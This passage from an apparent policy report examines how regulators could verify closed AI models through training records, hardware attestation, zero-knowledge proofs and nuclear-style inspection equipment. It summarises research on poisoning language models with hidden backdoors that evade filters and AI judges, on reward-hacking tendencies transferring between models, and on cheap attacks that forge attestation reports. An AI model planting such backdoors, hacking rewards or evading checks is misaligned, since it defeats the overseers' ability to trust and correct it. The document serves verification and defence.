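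*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the regulator's work further, to checking a signed log. A program on the developer's machines records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with a checksum of the data. The fingerprint after one update has to match the one before the next, so the developer can't make an unrecorded change between them. The program also repeats a random 1% of updates during training. For a model with 2 billion weights, these steps made training at most 19% slower.

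If undeclared data affected 250 updates, repeating 1% of updates would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one of them. If it affected only ten, the chance would be about 10%. Liu and Sharma's tests spread the undeclared data evenly, which makes it easier to detect.

Their practical version also assumes that the developer can't forge or alter the obfuscated program that signs the log. This may be reasonable for a public leaderboard, one of their intended uses. It is harder to justify for a company that might have its government's help, since the program runs on machines the company controls. They also describe a slower version, based on zero-knowledge proofs, that doesn't require this assumption.

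### Poison in the declared data

All these methods help establish which data the developer used. But if the declared data includes the examples that teach a hidden function, every segment will still match and every checksum will still be correct.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how many poisoned documents are needed to give a model a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents still worked when they made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

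A behaviour more complex than gibberish might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. A developer that plants its own backdoor can avoid this weakening by adding the poisoned examples at the end of training. When Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data instead, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

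In a dataset the size of Open-1B's, 250 poisoned documents would be about one in 1.3 million. An inspector who read a million random documents would have only slightly better than an even chance of seeing a poisoned one. Sampling worked much better in Lamerton and Roger's experiment because at least 3% of their training conversations were poisoned.

The inspector therefore has to scan everything with software. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text would not protect a very large model. An attacker could supply a thousand times as much poison, and it would still make up only about 0.0003% of the data. (They assume shorter documents than Souly and colleagues used, whose figures would give about 0.0004%.)

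The regulator's task is easier than the developer's in one respect, because a regulator only needs to find one clear example of poison, while a developer that wants a clean model has to remove nearly all of it. If a scanner recognises just 2% of poisoned documents, and its misses are independent, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one of 250. But a scanner that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would produce about 332,000 false alarms in Open-1B's dataset, and somebody would have to sort through them. A stronger AI model could do this well, as long as the poisoned documents contain something suspicious.

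### Traits that pass through harmless data

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which the training data contained nothing noticeably suspicious. They told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with a particular animal, such as the cat, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They trained a second model, the student, on these numbers. The student sometimes expressed a fondness for the same animal, although the numbers never mentioned it. This is called subliminal learning.

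Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that backdoors and a tendency to cheat by hacking can pass between models through unrelated text, just as a harmless fondness for cats can. In a chess environment, the student model hacked in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the untrained version. The size of the effect depended heavily on the set-up.

Researchers disagree about the conditions under which subliminal learning occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it results from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Banerjee and Aarne thought it worked only when teacher and student came from the same original model. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites later work in which a trait passed between models with different architectures through ordinary language.

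In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the effect into a poisoning attack that worked regardless of which model wrote the data and which was trained on it. The attack survived 11 defences that filter or change the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. It could also plant a behaviour triggered by a password. Banerjee and Aarne note that an AI judge failed to filter out the poison even when told how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for.

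Some research describes "inductive backdoors", in which neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears in the training data. The model infers both from a wider pattern in the data.

A regulator therefore can't clear a model just by reading its training data. Earlier methods for detecting subliminal data required knowing the trait it transmits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tries to detect such data without that knowledge. Draganov and colleagues recommend examining the finished model, including its internal activity, as well as the training data.

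### When the developer keeps the record

Banerjee and Aarne write mainly about protecting a developer from intruders and disloyal employees. They recommend signed checkpoints, storage that nobody can overwrite, and a rule that several people must approve any change to the data. If an employee secretly replaces a dataset, these measures make the change easier to notice and trace.

A company under suspicion holds the signing keys, employs the people who approve changes and decides what goes into storage. Permanent storage would preserve its false entries as well as its true ones. These measures become more useful if an outsider takes part. The company could send the regulator a checksum of each checkpoint on the day the checkpoint is saved, and the regulator could be one of the parties that must approve changes. To deceive the regulator, the company would then have to decide what to falsify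 before training ended, without knowing which segments of training the inspectors would choose to check.

### Omitted runs

An accurate record of one training run may leave out others that affected the model:

- The developer could start from weights that it had already trained on undeclared data. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the starting weights from the seed.
- It could fine-tune the model after the recorded training ends. The regulator can detect this by comparing the checksum of the last recorded weights with that of the deployed model.
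- It could use an undeclared model to write training data or score answers. The checksums will still match, so the regulator needs the history of every model that contributed.
- It could practise on small models until it found poisoned data that passed every known scan. None of those models would appear in the final model's history.

A regulator could look for undeclared runs by comparing the developer's total computing with what the declared runs needed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a computing cluster as evidence of how the developer used the cluster. But practice runs on small models need little computing and could go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary experiments.

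### Secrets and personal data

A complete training record would show a competitor how to build the model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) therefore expects developers to refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings. Choi and colleagues suggest giving the verifier only checksums and sending the data and weights to an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a trusted data centre reruns the work and reports only whether it matches. The data centre would still need the developer's code, and the paper warns that governments may one day guard this information as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Secrecy also limits what the regulator learns, because a match confirms only that the developer used the declared data. Somebody still has to check that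 data for poisoned examples.

Training data also contains personal information, especially when developers use customers' conversations. European and Chinese law restrict sending such data abroad, so inspectors may have to work in the developer's country. Even a checksum can reveal something short and predictable, such as a phone number, because anyone can compute the checksums of all possible numbers and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each item before computing its checksum.

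If a customer asks the company to erase a conversation used in training, the company can keep its checksum, but nobody can rerun the segment of training that used it. A dishonest company could use such requests as an excuse to destroy evidence. The regulator could reduce this risk by rerunning its chosen segments soon after training, before many requests arrive.

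## Attestation and cryptographic proofs

A training record ends with the checksum of the finished weights. A regulator that uses the model over the internet still has to find out whether the developer's servers run those weights. The evidence can be a signed statement from the server's hardware, called attestation, or a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical proof that the regulator can check on its own computer.

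### How a server reports its software

Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the chip isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. The chip encrypts the memory this part uses, so even someone who opens the case should see only scrambled data. Intel and AMD build these environments into their server processors. Nvidia added one to its AI chips with the Hopper generation, but it works only alongside one from Intel or AMD.

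Nvidia has published few details of its system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by intercepting the traffic between an H100 chip and its drivers. A check has six stages:

1. During manufacture, the chip receives a secret key in the form of tiny fuses. The key is unique to that chip, and nobody can change it later.
2. When the chip starts, each stage of firmware has to carry a valid signature before it may run. The chip also computes checksums of its firmware and settings, known as measurements. It mixes some of these with its fused secret to make a second key, which signs reports.
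3. The customer's checking program, the verifier, sends a random number that it has never used before. The reply must include this number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The chip returns a signed report with 64 records, each containing the checksum of a piece of firmware or a setting.
5. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, which are signed statements about who or what a key belongs to. The chain leads from the key that signed the report to Nvidia's root key. The verifier also asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has withdrawn any of the certificates.
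6. The verifier downloads the expected measurements from Nvidia and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means failure.

This report covers only the AI chip. The server's main processor produces a separate report on the software it loaded at launch, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a customer has to verify both. Both are needed because Nvidia's check can pass even when the main processor has loaded a modified driver, as a user of Nvidia's developer forum found. A reply in the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explained that the check covers firmware on the AI chip and does not examine that driver directly.

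The model's weights need a separate check because the software normally loads them from a file after launch. The developer can write the measured software to accept only a file with a particular checksum. The regulator can then also use a valid pair of reports to identify which weights the server loaded.

### How much of the check comes from Nvidia

| Part of the check | Supplier |
|---|---|
| AI chip and its fused key | Nvidia |
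| Firmware and the signatures on it | Nvidia |
| Certificates and the service that withdraws them | Nvidia |
| Expected measurements | Nvidia |
| Verifier, as a local program or an online service | Nvidia, but others can write their own |
| Additional start-up controller on some boards | Microchip |
| Main processor and its report | Intel or AMD |

Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* lists most of these services as parts of a single suite. Intel offers a verifier that customers can run locally, but it still gets the expected measurements and certificate status from Nvidia. A regulator could protect itself against a rigged verifier by writing its own, but it would still be checking Nvidia's report against Nvidia's list of expected measurements.

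A valid report establishes that a device holding a certain key reported certain measurements. To conclude that the chip runs the reported firmware, the regulator has to assume that the chip measures itself accurately and that the key has never left it. Both assumptions depend on a component called the root of trust, which in this case Nvidia designed. A rigged chip could report the expected values no matter what it was running. Nvidia could also certify a key that belongs to no chip and use it to sign reports on an ordinary computer.

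Even an accurate report would not reveal most of what the Chinese regulator feared in the H20. The records cover firmware and settings, so a 500-hour timer in the power circuit would not change them. If Nvidia had put the timer in its official firmware instead, the measurement would still match the expected value, because Nvidia would have computed that value from the same file.

The report is much better evidence against other suspects. A data centre technician who replaced the firmware would normally cause a mismatch. A ministry that distrusts a model's developer but trusts Nvidia and Intel can also learn something useful about which model the developer runs. The report adds less for a Chinese ministry that buys from an American developer, because the chip makers are under the same government as the developer.

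Outsiders can't yet examine the whole system. When Gu and colleagues switched on the chip's protection and read about 4.2 million addresses in its control area, 1,042 still returned data. They could not determine what most such addresses do and called on Nvidia to explain. They also found that the server's operator could see and alter some of the information that accompanies encrypted commands, which might let the operator repeat or reorder the commands.

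The customer also can't tell from a report where the machine is. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert an attested connection to a compromised machine without the customer noticing. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

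### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on trusted execution that used cheap equipment. Each involved a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, gave access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven put its cost at less than 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025) reported that WireTap needed about $1,000 of equipment and mainly broke the secrecy of Intel's older trusted execution environment.

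The third attack, *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, did the most damage to attestation. For less than $1,000, they extracted a signing key from an Intel machine whose status was fully trusted and up to date. With that key they could sign reports for software that had no protection. They also presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads unprotected while passing Nvidia's check. They did not need to break Nvidia's chip, because its report was genuine. Instead, they forged Intel's part of the check, which should have tied that report to the right machine.

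These attacks work because the processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values. An earlier Intel design for personal computers avoided this, but it protected far less memory than a server needs. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has said it can't fix the problem by updating existing processors.

Intel and AMD did not promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such physical attacks fall outside what its protection covers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no mitigation for the same reason. This position is consistent with both companies' expectation that a data centre's operator will guard the machines.

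Two attacks from September 2026 went further. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a $159 device that drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. On Intel machines, this let them start a program with a backdoor and obtain a valid report that described it as a trusted one. Earlier active attacks of this kind worked only on an older type of memory (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes the other attack, in which an operator could forge valid reports on AMD servers using software alone.

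| Attack | Equipment | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Protection of memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | Secrecy of Intel's older environment |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Secrecy on Intel and AMD servers, and the truth of Intel's reports |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Integrity of memory on Intel and AMD servers, and the truth of Intel's reports |
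| Mior (2026) | None | Protection of memory on AMD servers, and the truth of AMD's reports |

A locked data centre removes much of the physical risk for an ordinary cloud customer. In a dispute between a developer and a foreign government, however, the developer under suspicion may control the data centre. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can open them whenever it likes, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say their device takes only minutes to install. After that, the attack runs entirely in software.

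The developer faces a similar problem if a government asks to host the model on its own machines, with trusted execution to keep the weights secret. The government would hold the machines and could try to extract the weights. Even a private cloud company might have to give the authorities access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list government-compelled access among the ways an attacker could reach a server.

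Some operators have responded by proving who holds a machine. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that an organisation sign the unique identifier of every processor it owns, so that a customer can reject reports from any other processor. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud companies. Sakurai regards this approach as a stopgap, because waiting for robust hardware is not realistic in 2026.

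The scheme would stop an outsider from passing off a computer in a garage as part of a well-guarded data centre. But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. If the organisation is the developer under suspicion, the regulator learns only that the developer has the server. The scheme would be more useful to the regulator if neither side controlled the data centre.

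### Open roots of trust

A regulator can rely less on a chip maker's word if the maker uses a public design for the root of trust. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is an open design for a small security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed, is a block that makers can build into larger processors. Both protect a device's identity key and help measure its firmware at startup.

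Because these designs are published, outsiders can examine them in ways that Gu's team could not examine Nvidia's. Engineers can read the description of the circuit, which is text much like source code, and run it in a simulator. They can try to prove that no sequence of commands releases the secret key. They can also rebuild the published start-up code and compute the expected measurements themselves instead of downloading them from the maker. A machine's owner can require that Caliptra's firmware carry the owner's signature as well as the maker's, so the maker can't change that firmware alone.

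The regulator's chip may still differ from the published design. The maker could alter the design before using it, and someone else could change the layout or tamper with the chip at the factory. The layout also often includes cells and memory blocks that the factory keeps confidential. The regulator therefore has to image the chip and compare it with the design. This is easier because a root of trust is small and because inspectors can learn from a public design what they should find, as in Huang's infrared check for extra memory.

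A matched root of trust would still be a small part of an AI processor. Caliptra could correctly measure a piece of closed firmware that contains a hidden function, and it could not detect a timer elsewhere on the chip. The maker normally still issues the certificates, so it could certify a key held outside any chip. A buyer that holds the chips can guard against this by recording each chip's public key on arrival and later accepting no others.

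### Proofs that do not depend on the server

With a zero-knowledge proof, the regulator doesn't have to trust the developer's hardware. Before the model goes into service, the developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short number that fixes them without revealing them. The developer then returns a proof with each answer. The proof shows that the agreed model, run with the committed weights on the regulator's question, produces that answer. It reveals nothing else about the weights. The regulator checks the proof with its own software, on a computer it chooses.

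It may seem odd that a short check can confirm a calculation with billions of steps. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*. The regulator can pick a random list of numbers, *r*, and test whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

If *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. With suitable arithmetic and *p* possible values for each entry of *r*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications and the test about 50 million. The regulator must see the matrices to run this simple version. Zero-knowledge systems apply related random tests to committed numbers without showing those numbers to the regulator.

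*NanoZK* (2026) shows how to build a proof for a whole model from separate proofs of its layers. The developer commits to the numbers that pass from each layer to the next and proves each layer. The regulator checks that the weights match the announced model and that each layer starts from the numbers the previous one produced. Several machines can prove different layers in parallel, and each layer's proof is only about 7 kilobytes.

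Making a proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an existing system called zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. The proof took more than six minutes to make and 2.36 seconds to check. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proofs of training, reports faster times for the operations its system covers. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured small models on an ordinary processor.

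| Source | Weights in the model | Length of text | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Verifiable AI* | 7 billion | Not comparable | 388 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 125 million | 512 tokens | 16 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | About 120 million | 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | About 770 million | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |

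The sources used different hardware and methods, so only figures from the same source are comparable. In *zkLLMPoT*, proofs for a model 104 times as large took only 8.3 times as long. DeepSeek-V3 is about 50 times as large as the biggest model in the table. A proof for 512 tokens from it would take about 13 minutes if that trend continued, or nearly two hours if the time grew in proportion to model size.

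A service that answers a million requests a day could not prove every answer. Each proof takes 131 seconds even for the 13-billion-weight model, so the service would need about 1,500 machines running constantly. The developer could instead commit to all its answers and prove the ones that the regulator picks afterwards. The regulator knows which answers matter most to it, unlike an inspector who samples a training run. It can demand proofs of every answer its defence ministry received during a crisis and sample the rest.

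These proof systems calculate with whole numbers, while models normally use rounded fractions, so the developer has to convert the model first. Because the converted version behaves slightly differently, the regulator should make sure that inspectors examine the version used in the proofs.

### Checking a sample by recomputing it

The regulator can get evidence with less computation if it accepts less certainty or if someone else is allowed to see the weights. In the main method of *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the developer commits to every intermediate number in a calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds. It then reveals the numbers along a path through the network, and the regulator recomputes only those. The check takes about 12 milliseconds, almost 200 times faster than checking the zkLLM proof. But the evidence is about 3.4 megabytes and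 includes some of the weights, so a developer would have to limit how many checks it allows. A single check could also miss a change that affects only a few parts of the network.

The most direct method is to run the same question through the same weights again. This takes less computing than producing the answer did, because a model generates an answer one token at a time but can process an existing text all at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the reduction at a factor of three to ten. Repeating 1% of all answers therefore adds roughly 0.1% to 0.3% to the service's computing.

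But an honest repetition may not give the same answer. As in training, rounding depends on the order of a calculation, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that this alone can change a model's output. The order can depend on which other customers' requests the chip is processing at the same time. *Vosti* (2026) points out that exact repetition therefore requires control over both the programs on the chip and the software that schedules the requests. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, now offer modes designed to give repeatable results.

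*DiFR* (2025) describes a check that tolerates small numerical differences. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server uses a random number to choose among them. A checker that runs the same model with the same random numbers should nearly always make the same choices. For example, if the model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, the server might choose "yes" whenever the random number is below 0.6. If the number is 0.37, a rounding error in the fifth decimal place doesn't change the choice. Many mismatches in one answer suggest that the server used another model or other settings. *DiFR* reports that the method detects even subtle misconfigurations. Its tests did not include speculative decoding, a common technique in which a server drafts several tokens ahead and then verifies them.

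A regulator that holds the weights can do all this itself, which is a good way to check whether the online version of a public model matches the downloaded one. For a closed model, someone else has to do it.

| Check | What the regulator has to trust | Who sees the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip makers and whoever holds the machine | The developer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and its own computer | The developer |
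| Revealed path | The same, and that the sample catches any change | The developer, and the regulator in part |
| Full recomputation | Whoever repeats the calculation | The developer and the checker |

### Proof of the right weights, whatever they contain

Zero-knowledge proofs can nearly eliminate one of the regulator's two doubts, whether the delivered product matches the sample. In the first section's example, this doubt raised the regulator's suspicion after a clean test from 2.1% to about 7%. If every important answer comes with a valid proof that the sample's weights produced it, the suspicion falls back to about 2.1%.

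Proving that an output came from particular weights doesn't show that those weights lack hidden functions. If the developer trained a model to write insecure code for a certain ministry, the committed weights contain that behaviour, and the developer can honestly prove that the insecure code came from them. The developer can also add secret instructions to the ministry's question before the model sees it. The regulator should therefore insist that the proof cover the complete input and that no part of the input be secret.

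A cryptographic proof does not keep the regulator's questions private, because the developer has to see them to answer. Trusted execution is meant to provide that privacy, so the two methods can complement each other. A proof also cannot keep a service running. If the developer or a hidden timer in its chips shuts the service down, the regulator receives neither an answer nor a proof.

Governments can also use the method to check the chips they buy. A ministry that runs its own model on foreign processors could have them produce a proof with each important result, then check the proof on a simpler computer that it trusts. The proof would fail if a hidden function altered the model's calculations, even if nobody knew its trigger, but not if the function only copied data or stopped the chip.

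To connect a proof to an earlier inspection of a closed model, the inspectors have to compute the commitment themselves from the file they examined, because a commitment supplied by the developer may belong to a different file. They also need a computer that won't leak the developer's weights to the government or show the inspectors a false commitment.

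## Inspection equipment trusted by both sides

Since at least the 1990s, nuclear weapons laboratories have tried to build instruments that can examine a secret object without revealing the secret or giving a false result. When a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, an inspector wants to confirm that the object is a warhead, but the measurements needed could also reveal how to build one. The host therefore fears that the instrument will leak its secrets, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged the instrument to approve a fake.

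Arms-control specialists use "authentication" for the inspector's assurance that the device gives genuine readings, and "certification" for the host's assurance that it leaks nothing. These aims conflict. The inspector wants to examine the device after the measurement, but by then it may contain secrets, so the host won't let it leave. The host wants to keep the device overnight to look for hidden transmitters, but then the inspector can't be sure what else the host did to it. The UK government uses "equipment authentication" for both aims. Both parties have to approve the equipment, agreeing that it can't acquire sensitive information and can perform only agreed tasks.

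When a regulator inspects a closed AI model, the developer acts as the host and the regulator as the inspector. The developer fears that the inspection computer will copy the model's weights, while the regulator fears that it will approve every model it tests.

### Information barriers

Radioactive material gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector can recognise plutonium from the pattern of those energies, called a spectrum. A detailed spectrum may also reveal secrets of a warhead's design. An information barrier is equipment that analyses the spectrum internally and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light.

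Britain offered in 2005 to work with other countries on verifying dismantlement, and in 2007 it began developing an information barrier with Norway, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2012). The two countries tested their methods in a role-play that reversed their real positions. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power, and Britain played Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons. In June 2009 British inspectors visited a mock dismantlement plant in Norway and tried out two jointly designed prototypes of the barrier, in what the UK-Norway Initiative (2010) describes as the technology's first field test. The countries swapped roles in 2010 and paid more attention to how a weapons site's safety and security rules affect an inspection.

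Joint design lets each side check the plans for the inspection equipment, but each side still needs evidence that the finished equipment follows them. A regulator faces the same problem in checking that a chip matches its design.

American laboratories worked on this problem for longer. In 1997 they showed that an instrument could compare a warhead's spectrum with a stored template without revealing classified data, but it relied on a laptop, which is hard to inspect. Its 2001 successor, the Trusted Radiation Identification System, has two separate processors. The "red" side handles the secret spectrum, and the "black" side passes on only approved messages. But one important component was outside the protected enclosure, and one chip contained data that the software checks did not cover. Designers completed a second version in 2011. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System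 (3G-TRIS)* describes another redesign, intended partly to make authentication and certification easier.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* presents a newer design in which the parties supply the hardware and the firmware separately. Trust in the electronics remains the main difficulty after more than twenty years of work. In *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, Padilla notes that many good ways to measure a warhead already exist, and that the hard part is building an electronic barrier that an inspector can authenticate.

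### Choosing devices at random

The inspector can't examine a device after it has measured a warhead, so the two sides can build several identical devices and randomly choose one to use and others to take away and examine.

Suppose the host supplies ten devices, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine home to examine. If the host rigged only one, it has a 10% chance of being the one used. If the host rigged more than one, the inspector takes at least one of them home. Cheating therefore succeeds at most 10% of the time, provided that the inspector can recognise a rigged device. If the inspector has only a 60% chance of recognising the alteration, a host that rigs all ten in the same way goes undetected 40% of the time.

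Random selection works less well for AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) points out that there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical. If one altered chip is enough to expose a whole cluster's secrets, sampling can't rule out the danger.

### Old, simple processors

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed using a processor simple and old enough that neither side has much reason to distrust it. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* describes an information barrier based on the 6502, a 1975 chip that powered the Apple II computer. Its transistors, about 3,500 in total, are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. Its makers could not have known it would be used to inspect warheads decades later, so they had no reason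 to plant a function for that purpose.

A 6502 processor could do small jobs that an AI inspection depends on, such as comparing two checksums or switching on a green light. It can't run a language model. It can directly address only 64 kilobytes of memory, and Nvidia's Rubin processor has almost 100 million times as many transistors.

Harack and colleagues make a similar suggestion for AI data centres. Monitoring devices outside the AI chips don't need the newest technology, so two states could make them together in an older factory or inspect them afterwards. They warn that simple chips are easier to attack, so both sides would have to guard the devices after inspecting them.

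### Comparing warheads without recording them

Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston went further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), proposing a method in which the instrument never records the secret. It compares the object under inspection with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through both and counting how many reach each of many detectors. The detectors need no electronics because they contain tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them.

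Before the test, the host secretly preloads each detector with bubbles. Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* explains that the preload is the agreed total minus the count a real warhead should produce. If the agreed total is 5,000 and a real warhead lets about 3,000 neutrons reach a certain detector, the host preloads about 2,000 bubbles. After a test on a real warhead, the inspector counts 5,000 bubbles, give or take about 70 by chance. Every detector shows about the same total, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's shape.

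A fake might let 3,500 neutrons through and produce a total of 5,500, far too many to be chance. A cheating host could try to hide this by preloading only 1,500 bubbles. But the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which set is used on the reference warhead. If the sets differ and the toss goes against the host, the fake shows 5,500 and the reference warhead shows 4,500. The host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round, and about one chance in a thousand of escaping it for ten rounds.

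The method shows only that the object matches the reference. The inspector needs another reason to believe that the reference is a real warhead, such as having chosen it at random from missiles on duty. The measurement is also harder to trust because the inspector may not examine the preloads, the preloading process or the detectors, according to GlobalSpec, a trade website. Sandia's researchers tried to avoid this problem with a different imaging technique. Research on such physical encryption continues, for example in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026).

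### Plans for a jointly controlled computer

A warhead inspector knows which signature to look for, but an AI regulator wants to confirm the absence of a function it can't describe. Its instrument therefore has to run many different tests, and those tests may be secret too. A computer that both sides trust would have to protect each side's secrets from the other.

Harack and colleagues propose a "neutral mutually verified data center", probably in a country not closely aligned with either side. Both parties would inspect the building and equipment, and nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines if the other tried to seize them. They think construction could start immediately, but say nobody has publicly shown how to secure such a place against the most capable states.

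Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of checks on how states use large numbers of AI chips:

- Security features in the chips record what the chips do.
- Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors measure things like power use, which shows roughly how much computing took place.
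- Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence supply the other three layers.

Some versions of this plan need "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides can physically guard, to analyse the collected data. Baker and colleagues say these clusters still need to be built. They expect that states could get round the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress.

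The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a cheater has to defeat all of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace technology that isn't ready.

### What exists so far

In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system uses network taps to record traffic and the DiFR method to check whether the declared model produced the recorded answers. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment. That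 team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

| Equipment | Stage |
|---|---|
| Information barriers for warheads | Working prototypes, with a field test at a mock weapons plant |
| Information barrier with a 6502 processor | Prototype |
| Network taps and recomputation for AI | Pilot on one rack |
| Test site for attacks on AI verification equipment | In operation |
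| Trusted clusters and neutral data centres | Proposals |
| Advanced AI chips that rival states make together | Proposal |

The AI prototypes could help to verify claims such as "this computer is running the model that passed these tests", but they are not designed to find hidden functions. They also use Nvidia chips, which a regulator that suspects Nvidia would not accept as neutral.

### One possible inspection

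Suppose a ministry wants to use a closed foreign model over the internet. An inspection could go as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a type of server, the program that will run the tests and the rule for a pass. One server may be enough. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and eight H200 chips have more than 1,100 gigabytes of memory.
2. A neutral buyer orders several identical servers on the open market without saying what they are for. The two sides choose one by dice, and each takes others away to examine.
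3. They put the chosen server in a sealed room with no network connection. Both sides guard the door.
4. The developer loads the weights. The server computes a commitment to them and displays it, so the regulator can later demand proofs that the online service uses the same weights.
5. The regulator loads its secret tests in encrypted form. These can include scanners that examine the weights as well as questions for the model. The developer has read the program that runs the tests, but not the tests.
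6. The server works for a period fixed in advance and then shows a green or red light. A fixed period prevents the running time from revealing anything.
7. Both sides watch as technicians destroy every part that can store data.

The server is the weakest point because it could itself have a hidden function, triggered by the developer's weights. It might test every other model correctly but always pass this one. The regulator can include models with planted backdoors among the files to be tested, which would expose a server that passes everything, but not one that recognises the developer's file. Trusted execution could keep the two sides' data apart inside the server, but cheap attacks have defeated it when the attacker had access to the machine, so guarding the server matters as much as encrypting the data.

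The parties could repeat the tests on a second server with chips from another country and require the results to match. This makes a false pass less likely, because both servers would have to be rigged, but it makes a leak of the model's weights more likely, because one rigged server could be enough. If each server has an independent 10% chance of being rigged, there is a 1% chance that both are and a 19% chance that at least one is. A developer worried about a leak might therefore refuse the second server. Physical isolation reduces this risk, since a server that secretly copies the weights still needs a way to get them out of the room.

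Inspection equipment can itself leak information. Harack and colleagues note that power measurements taken a thousand times a second can reveal data from a protected chip, so the two sides might record only averages.

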